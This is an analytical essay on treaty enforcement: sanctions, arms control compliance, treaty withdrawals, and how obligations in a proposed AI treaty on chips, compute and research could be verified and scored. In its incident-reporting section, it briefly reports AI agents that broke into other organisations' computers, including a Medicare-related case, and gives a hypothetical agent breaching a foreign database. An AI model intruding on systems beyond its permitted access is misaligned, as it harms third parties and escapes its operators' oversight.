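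Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026) cites Al Jazeera figures showing that prices in Iran were 89% higher in October than a year earlier, and food prices 112% higher. War, blockade and American sanctions all contributed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the UN measures. Some money still gets past the restrictions. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the US Treasury identified about $14.7 billion of transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 that might be linked to Iran's shadow banking network.

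The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, probably by more than any sanction had. They also left the agency knowing less about Iran's uranium than it knew on the day of its finding. Iran now has a reason to hide what survived, because it could expect any site it declares to be attacked.

### How often sanctions succeed

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known count in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two:

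success score = policy result × contribution of sanctions

A case's score was the product of its ratings on the two scales, and a score of 9 or more counted as a success, so a case needed at least 3 on both. If the target gave way completely (4) but sanctions played only a minor part (2), the score was 8 and the case was a failure. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases succeeded, or about 35%. The 2007 edition, which added Barbara Oegg as an author, covered more cases and found almost the same success rate.

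| Goal | Cases | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes from the earlier edition and accepted five. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and that three were too unclear to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded in 5 of 115 cases, or about 4%.

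Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can work alone, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions help. Governments rarely use sanctions alone, so her question is more useful for most purposes. Pape's count is still a reason for caution about using sanctions to replace force. Both counts depend on judgement. Libya, for example, could score 4 for the result, but the score for the sanctions' contribution would depend on whether the scorer believed Leverett or the Bush administration.

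Neither count allows for sanctions that were not meant to change the target's behaviour. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, divided UN sanctions since 1991 into 63 episodes and identified the purposes of each. Sanctions can coerce a state into changing its behaviour, constrain it by denying it the means to continue, or signal that it has broken a norm. The group judged sanctions effective at coercion in about 10% of episodes, at constraint in 28% and at signalling in 27%.

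By these definitions, the embargo on Iraq failed for years to coerce full cooperation but constrained rearmament rather well. The early sanctions on North Korea signalled disapproval and did little else. A constraint does not need the target's consent, which helps explain the higher rate, but it lasts only as long as other governments keep enforcing it.

### The threats that worked

These counts mostly cover sanctions that governments imposed, not ones they only threatened. A state that fears sanctions enough gives way before they are imposed, so its case is usually missing from the data. The states that remain are mostly those that had already decided they could withstand the sanctions. This selection effect makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

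Counting only imposed sanctions can understate how well a sanctions policy works, because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. Suppose 50 governments would start a forbidden programme if nobody threatened them. The threat of sanctions stops 40. The other ten go ahead, and two of them give up after sanctions begin. The policy has stopped 42 of 50, or 84%, but a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 2 in 10, or 20%. If a stronger threat stopped 45 and the five most determined governments never gave up, the researcher would find a success rate of zero, even though the policy had stopped 90%.

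Nicholas Miller tested this for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions more credible by passing laws that cut off American aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. Miller found that from then on, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection were much less likely to start a weapons programme. The states that still started one were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. In the inequality g ≤ p × L, the laws raised p for every state, but L was large only for states with close American ties.

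More states also joined the NPT in the same period, and the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on tighter controls. A state under American protection has less need for a bomb of its own. Miller tries to control for such differences statistically, but he cannot remove them all. Even so, his account, unlike the others, explains why sanctions so often fail against the states that face them while so few states have tried to build a bomb.

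The finding suggests that the threat of sanctions is most likely to restrain middle-sized states that rely on a few suppliers and markets. It is less likely to restrain China or the United States, since neither depends on any other country as much as the states deterred in Miller's study depended on Washington. The finding also supports penalties that governments know about before they decide whether to comply, because they cannot be deterred by a sanction that the Council has yet to debate.

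### Costs to civilians

Sanctions on a whole economy fall mostly on people who had no part in the breach. In Iraq, incomes and public services collapsed, and from 1996 the UN had to let the country sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Many writers also concluded that sanctions had killed half a million children, after a 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi authorities suggested that the death rate of young children in the south and centre had more than doubled. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that several surveys taken after the invasion found no such rise, and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the earlier figures.

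Research across many countries also points to serious harm. Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot estimated in 2025 that sanctions imposed outside the UN, by single governments or groups of governments, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year. They found no statistically clear effect for UN sanctions. The exact number is uncertain because governments often sanction countries already in conflict or economic crisis, and a statistical model can only partly separate the harm caused by sanctions from the harm caused by the crisis.

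To limit harm to civilians, the Council has mostly used targeted measures since the mid-1990s, such as freezing the assets of named officials, banning their travel or blocking the sale of particular goods. In December 2022 it also exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. Targeted measures harm civilians much less than a total embargo would, but they still do some harm. Banks may refuse lawful payments for medicine because checking each one costs more than they would earn from it. The Council can also widen the measures when they fail. By 2017 it had extended its sanctions on North Korea from luxury goods to textiles, an industry that employed many ordinary workers.

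Narrow measures also put less pressure on the government, and the Consortium's 10% success rate for coercion is for targeted sanctions. But a broad embargo is not necessarily better, since twelve years of one never persuaded Saddam to account fully for his weapons. The case for targeted measures is stronger where a programme depends on a few imported goods that civilians can do without, because blocking those goods can slow the programme whether or not the government gives in.

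## Powerful states, and states that leave

The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on any of its five permanent members, because each can veto the resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The Council therefore could not penalise China or the United States for breaking an AI treaty. Either country could also lawfully leave the treaty, since arms control and climate treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice.

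### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best example of a great power correcting a breach under pressure involves a Soviet radar station in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Its negotiators knew that large radars would take longer to build than any other part of a nationwide defence, so restricting them would give each side years of warning if the other began building such a defence. Article VI(b) required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk that met neither requirement. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

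President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). The next report dropped the qualification (Reagan Library, 1985). The 1984 report also repeated the yellow rain accusation, which gave sceptics a reason to distrust the rest of it. That accusation depended on laboratory tests and refugees' memories, whereas satellites could photograph the radar and anyone could compare its position with the words of the treaty.

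Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. But in an internal note of December 1986, published in translation by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna's direction contradicted the treaty. Eleven months later *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a paper in the same collection by six senior officials including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, set out possible deals. The Soviet Union could mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, it could dismantle the equipment if both governments gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the ABM Treaty. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international space research centre.

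Washington accepted none of these offers. Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, advised Secretary of State George Shultz that both antennas and their buildings had to be removed. If they stayed, the Soviet Union could quickly finish the radar later, and the United States would lose the years of warning that the treaty was supposed to give it.

In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* of 31 August 1988, the U.S. government said it would not conclude START, the treaty then under negotiation to cut long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar stood. The Pentagon also looked for stronger measures. In *Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci sent the White House eleven options, including fifty more Minuteman missiles and a boycott of the ABM Treaty's consultative commission. He wrote that all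 of them had drawbacks and that it was difficult to find anything that gave direct leverage over Moscow. His department had already rejected a plan to delay the retirement of two missile submarines, because both would run out of fuel in 1989. He called the refusal to sign START "a most fitting political response".

In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to take the radar down without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated" the treaty. Dismantling had begun by the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The two presidents signed START in July 1991.

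The American demand stayed the same for years, sustained by regular reports to Congress. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, recalled in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that prominent supporters of arms control, such as George Kennan and Robert McNamara, also called the radar a violation. Moscow therefore had little prospect of a better offer from a friendlier administration. It also had little to lose by giving up the radar. Krepon cites two former Soviet officials who wrote that the military had chosen the inland site mainly because building in the far north would have cost more. In the inequality g ≤ p × L, the gain (g) was a saving on construction, detection (p) was certain from 1983, and the loss (L) was a treaty that Gorbachev badly wanted.

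A leader with no interest in START would have lost nothing by keeping the radar. Even Gorbachev held out for more than four years, and publicity may have prolonged the dispute. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face". Shevardnadze told Shultz in 1988 that the Soviet side would have preferred to settle it privately, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

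The same record shows how differently the two powers treated their own radars. Shevardnadze asked for a visit to Thule, since the Soviet Union had let members of Congress see Krasnoyarsk. Shultz answered that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He argued that the United States could legally modernise its radars at Thule and Fylingdales because it had radars at both sites before 1972. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov objected that the new radars were of a new and far more powerful type. The objection was reasonable, but the United States kept both radars. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice.

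### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 km, and accused the United States of installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

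Inspectors could not settle the matter, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it allowed mobile launchers for missiles with a range below 500 km. By his account, Russia fired the same missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful, but together they allowed Russia to develop a long-range missile that could be launched from a truck.

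The United States put two Russian companies on a trade blacklist in 2017, and in December 2018 its NATO allies endorsed its charge that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia kept the missile at issue. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and it left the treaty on 2 August (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025). Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

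By then the United States had pressed the charge for almost as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk, but Moscow had much less reason to give way this time. Krepon guessed that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover weapons it thought Gorbachev should never have given up. He called this speculative, but it fits Russia's behaviour. If he was right, threatening to end the treaty would have done little, since such a threat restrains only a government that wants to keep the treaty. The United States had its own reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

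### New START from finding to expiry

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make eighteen inspections a year. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, saying that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November it canceled a meeting of the treaty's joint commission at four days' notice.

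In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach for refusing inspections and failing to hold the meeting. The finding did not concern the number of weapons. Russia's last declaration had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His government cited American support for Russia's "strategic defeat" and a fundamental change of circumstances, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In December 2023 it also cited a fundamental change of circumstances when it suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of State. The American case was stronger, because Russia had already left that treaty and was at war with one of its members. No neutral body ruled on either claim.

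The United States responded to Russia's breaches in kind. It withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, then its notifications and the flight data from its missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. International law permits such countermeasures if they are proportionate and reversible and aim to bring the other side back into compliance. The United States continued to observe the limits on weapons, and in May 2023 it voluntarily published its weapons totals.

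Russia never readmitted the inspectors. It had already given up the exchange of information, so it lost little when the United States withheld its own data. Both governments said they were keeping to the limits, but the State Department reported in early 2025 that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed below 1,550 warheads throughout 2024.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a treaty that included China (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia argued that Britain and France should then also be covered (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). On 6 February the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick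 arms talks needed*, 2026). In late September its spokesman was still complaining that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised in Shenzhen to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. Trump said China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more. Those 2,000 weapons would be about half of the American stockpile.

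### Canada and the United States leave climate agreements

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. This allowed it about 2.8 billion tonnes over the five years, but it was heading for about 3.5 billion. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said compliance would mean sending C$14 billion abroad, or about C$20 for each of the 700 million excess tonnes.

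Canada's year of notice ended on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year period ended. Countries did not have to settle their final accounts until 2015, so the enforcement branch never had an excess to judge and could not apply the 1.3 rule. Domestic pressure also failed. Opposition parties had passed a law in 2007 that required the government to plan for meeting the target, but a federal court held in 2008 that judges could not enforce it, and parliament repealed it in 2012.

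Kyoto's penalty was therefore weakest against the country furthest from its target, which risked at most some damage to its reputation by leaving.

The Paris Agreement has no such penalty to escape, but the United States has left it twice. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. Members could not give notice in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the United States did not leave until 4 November 2020. It rejoined under President Joe Biden 107 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so once that withdrawal takes effect, a later president would have to rejoin both.

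No other state had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by November 2026, when the agreement still had 194 parties. But the remaining members could do nothing to make the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, stay.

### Withdrawal clauses

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a right to leave can make cooperation easier. Governments accept more demanding obligations when they know they can get out if a treaty turns out badly. However, the same right also lets them leave a treaty that has merely become inconvenient.

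| Treaty | Notice | Main condition | Who has left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT | 3 months | Extraordinary events threaten supreme interests | North Korea (2003, disputed) |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Same | United States (2002) |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Same | United States (2019) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Same | Nobody |
| New START | 3 months | Same | Nobody; expired in 2026 |
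| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Four years under its first limits | Nobody |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1 year | Three years' membership | Canada (2012) |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | Three years' membership | United States (2020, 2026) |

The security treaties have shorter notice periods than the climate agreements because governments wanted to be able to react quickly to a new threat, although a sudden exit from a security treaty is more dangerous. Each state also decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention require it to give the Security Council its reasons for leaving, but it does not need the Council's approval.

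A state that gives notice of withdrawal must comply with the treaty until the notice period ends. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it normally remains responsible for earlier breaches even after it leaves. Canada avoided such responsibility by leaving the Kyoto Protocol before a breach could be established.

The other members also need to know how quickly a departing state could do what the treaty forbade. Under the ABM Treaty, the radars gave them years of warning beyond the six months' notice. An AI treaty that left large data centres intact would give almost no warning beyond the notice period. At the chip speed used in the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours at full capacity, or about three days at a more realistic 40%. The state could lawfully wait for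 its notice to expire and cross that threshold the same week.

### Selective enforcement

The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran over their weapons programmes, while Russia and the United States left or suspended treaties and lost no rights under them. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), written after India's nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh attacked an order that let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to the rest. The legal scholar Thomas Franck had argued more generally, in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), that states feel more obliged to follow a rule when its enforcers treat like cases alike. If strong states escape enforcement, others will conclude that the rule exists to serve the strong, and will comply less.

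Defenders of unequal enforcement reply that each additional nuclear-armed state increases the danger, so stopping Libya was worthwhile even though Russia kept its arsenal. They also argue that great powers do not need penalties, because each can respond in kind if the other breaches the treaty. The political scientist Robert Keohane analysed this mechanism in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986).

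The record gives little support to the prediction that unfairness drives states out of treaties. Only North Korea has left the NPT in more than fifty years. Other members stayed even after 2008, when the main nuclear exporters exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, from their trade restrictions. Unfairness instead causes problems when governments ask for stronger rules. In its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil rejected any additions to its NPT obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. It still has no additional protocol, so the IAEA cannot give it the broader conclusion. Brazil may also want to protect its enrichment technology from inspectors, but the unequal treaty gives it a respectable reason to refuse the protocol.

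Restraining weaker states reduces a danger only to the extent that those states create it. A small country's first nuclear bomb can transform the security of a whole region. In climate policy, China and the United States together produce more than 40% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, so limiting only other countries would leave much of the problem in place. Frontier AI is closer to the climate case, because the most capable models come mainly from companies in the same two countries. A treaty that bound only other states could stop a prohibited training run from moving abroad, but would do little about the runs its drafters fear most.

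The claim about reciprocity holds only if each government would rather have both sides comply than have both free of the treaty's limits. Gorbachev had that preference, and he gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar. By the last years of the INF Treaty, neither Moscow nor Washington clearly had it. New START is an intermediate case, because both governments said they kept to its limits for three years after Russia stopped the inspections.

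Reciprocity also puts states outside the dispute at risk. If China ran a forbidden training run and the United States responded with one of its own, the other members of an AI treaty would face two dangerous models instead of one. The American response under New START is a safer example, because the United States withheld information and access while keeping to the treaty's limits. That response did not bring the inspectors back, but it also did not add any weapons.

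## Which AI obligations can be scored, and by whom

Satellites exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they could not check some obligations in an AI treaty, such as a ban on certain research. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that others can verify and audit. This is true of some duties in the draft treaties but doubtful for others, so a rating body would have to separate the facts it can establish from the judgements it has to make.

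### Chip declarations

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The register lists the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers. The state must update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.

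Whether a state submitted its chip register on time is a yes-or-no fact. Inspectors can then check the register with the bookkeeping the IAEA uses for uranium, and chips are easier to count because they come in whole numbers. If a state registers 50,000 chips, receives 8,000, exports 3,000 and destroys 1,000, it should have 54,000. If inspectors count 53,940, then 60 chips are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. The reason they are missing is a matter of judgement, since theft, smuggling or careless record-keeping could each explain it.

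The register does not reveal undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15%. It had looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should find many more. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

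The percentage of chips declared would therefore be a misleading score. If registers covered 99% of the world's 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be undeclared. If those were as fast as H100s, they could fill twenty clusters of 10,000, each of which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

New chips are much easier to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors who tracked every new chip from the factory would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. They also find that this search is the first part of verification to fail as the forbidden cluster gets smaller. They did not consider consumer graphics cards or political obstacles, so the real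 problem is probably harder.

### Training limits

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × top speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips reach. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so 1,000 of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.03 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, just over the limit. If inspectors knew only that utilisation was between 35% and 45%, the total could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.15 × 10^24, and they could not say whether the state had complied. The same uncertainty would not matter for a run ten times as large. Inspectors can therefore establish compliance for most runs, but they have to make a judgement about those close to the limit unless they have logs of the operations performed.

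Scher and colleagues' draft makes the calculation of training compute harder to evade. A developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute before it starts a run above 10^22 FLOP. It can't reduce the count by using less precise arithmetic. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and developers had released many of them publicly.

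Inspectors could also check a data centre's work after it is done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which a verifier makes timestamped digital fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves the site. The operator must later show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. The method can expose false declarations about a known cluster, but it can't find clusters that inspectors don't know about.

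### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Evidence would come from interviews, employment records, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might track many of them. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It* would monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

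Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might still leave no trace. Even complete evidence would not always show whether research was allowed. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence but encourages research on particular applications. A technique that makes medical imaging models cheaper to train might also make general-purpose models cheaper to train, and experts could reasonably disagree about which rule applied.

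A rating body could record as fact whether a state had outlawed the research, set penalties and appointed an agency to enforce them. It would have to judge whether the research had stopped, and a written opinion with reasons would be a more honest way to publish that judgement than a number.

### Access for inspectors

Access is among the easiest obligations to score because inspectors know firsthand whether a state let them in and how long they waited. The draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site. An operator could delete files in that time but would struggle to remove thousands of chips, because officials could search vehicles leaving the site.

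*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, claiming that inspectors who could question staff and examine equipment would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for sites the inspectors know about. If nobody asked to inspect a state in a given year, the rating body should leave the state's access score blank rather than award full marks, because the state did not have to show that year that it would let inspectors in.

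### Domestic licensing

It is easy to check whether a state has a licensing law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's mandatory registration and testing of models as part of the world's most extensive AI regulation. The system shows that a major AI power can license models without dramatically slowing its industry. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt models that a developer keeps to itself, so China could score well on them even if a developer there were training a model in secret.

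Assessors judge how well a law works from evidence such as surprise checks, refused applications and fines. The Financial Action Task Force rates countries separately on the content of their laws against money laundering and on the results. An AI rating could do the same, to identify registries that are required by law but don't function in practice.

### Incident reporting

The draft treaties cover incidents in less detail. Scher and colleagues would require a state that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it. They would also require a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries in restricted research. A broader duty might also cover AI agents that break into other organisations' computers.

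A government may fail to report such an incident because it does not know about it. In 2026 AI companies learned late of intrusions by their own agents, including in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If a company has not noticed what its agent did, it cannot tell its government, which would then be mistaken in sincerely reporting that no incidents occurred.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign database on 1 March. The company notices on 20 April and tells its government on 24 April, and the government informs the treaty body on 26 April. If the treaty required a report within three days of the incident, the state would be almost eight weeks late despite having done nothing wrong. If the three days started when the government found out, the state would have complied, and the company's four-day delay would be a matter for domestic law. Defining the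 starting date makes lateness a yes-or-no question, but under the second rule someone would still have to establish when officials first knew.

The rating body could take incidents that outsiders, such as victims, discovered independently and check what share the state had already reported. If there were ten of these and the state had already reported seven, its reporting rate would be about 70%. The estimate is rough, since outsiders tend to notice larger incidents, but a government couldn't improve it by looking less carefully, as it could if the body simply counted incidents.

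### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10^23 two years later:

10^24 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^23

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about two years to train the original model, but two years later it could train an equivalent one in less than three months, based on the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft.

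Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had fallen about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Their margin of error ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

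| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10^23 | 8.7 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^22 | 2.8 years |

The last column matters because the draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP. These rates may overstate the problem for a treaty with a low cap. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, and that progress for small models had been far slower. Scher and colleagues would also ban the research that drives the trend. But a single invention can suddenly reduce the compute needed. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

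If the cap were never revised, a state could get the same mark for compliance every year while its companies trained increasingly dangerous models under it. Most drafts therefore allow thresholds to be changed. In Scher and colleagues' version, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The whole agreement is reviewed every three years, by which time the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen 27-fold, at a threefold rate each year. Miotti and Wasil's yearly meeting would limit the fall between revisions to threefold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months, which would limit it to about 20%.

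Frequent changes to the compute threshold complicate scoring, because a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP might be lawful when it starts and forbidden before it ends. The rating body could judge each run by the threshold in force on the day it began and print that threshold beside each year's grades.

A limit on what models can do would avoid the drift, but nobody can yet score compliance with it reliably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Slightly rewording a test question can change the result, and testers can't anticipate every dangerous use. Tests are more useful for deciding when to lower the compute threshold, the role Scher and colleagues give them.

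### A company's breach and a state's

Private companies train most frontier AI models, but states would be the parties to the treaty. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not automatically responsible for everything that happens on its territory.

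A state that did not cause a harm may still have had a duty to prevent it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide at Srebrenica, but had broken its obligation to try to prevent it. An AI treaty could likewise distinguish a forbidden training run ordered by a defence ministry, which breaks the state's own obligation, from one conducted by a company that deceived a competent regulator, where the state may have done all it reasonably could.

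Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unclear whether a state is responsible for a run it did not know about. Each state promises not to conduct runs above the limit and "to not permit" any entity in its jurisdiction to do so. A government that knew nothing of a run could say that it never permitted it, while others could reply that the draft also requires states to prevent dangerous development. The draft is clearer about cross-border work, since its research ban applies to all three states if a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

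Treating every company's breach as the state's own would penalise countries with large AI industries. If each developer had a 1% chance of breaking the rules in a given year despite good supervision, a state with 40 developers would have a 33% chance of at least one breach, while a state with two would have a 2% chance. A fairer score would measure how quickly the regulator found the breach, stopped the training run and reported it.

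Companies' promises are weak evidence of a state's compliance. The White House accord calls for each company to hire an outside auditor but sets no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Even if all six companies passed their audits, the results might not be comparable, and they would not show whether the American government could detect a company that had not signed.

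### Who would do the checking

Past arms treaties offer some guidance on who should inspect. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left. Inspectors from an international institution appeared in 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9% of those in bilateral ones.

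Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors. But all ten clauses protecting states' own satellites and other monitoring equipment from interference were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors recommend that a multilateral AI treaty include such protection too, because governments would probably do some of the monitoring of chips and power use themselves.

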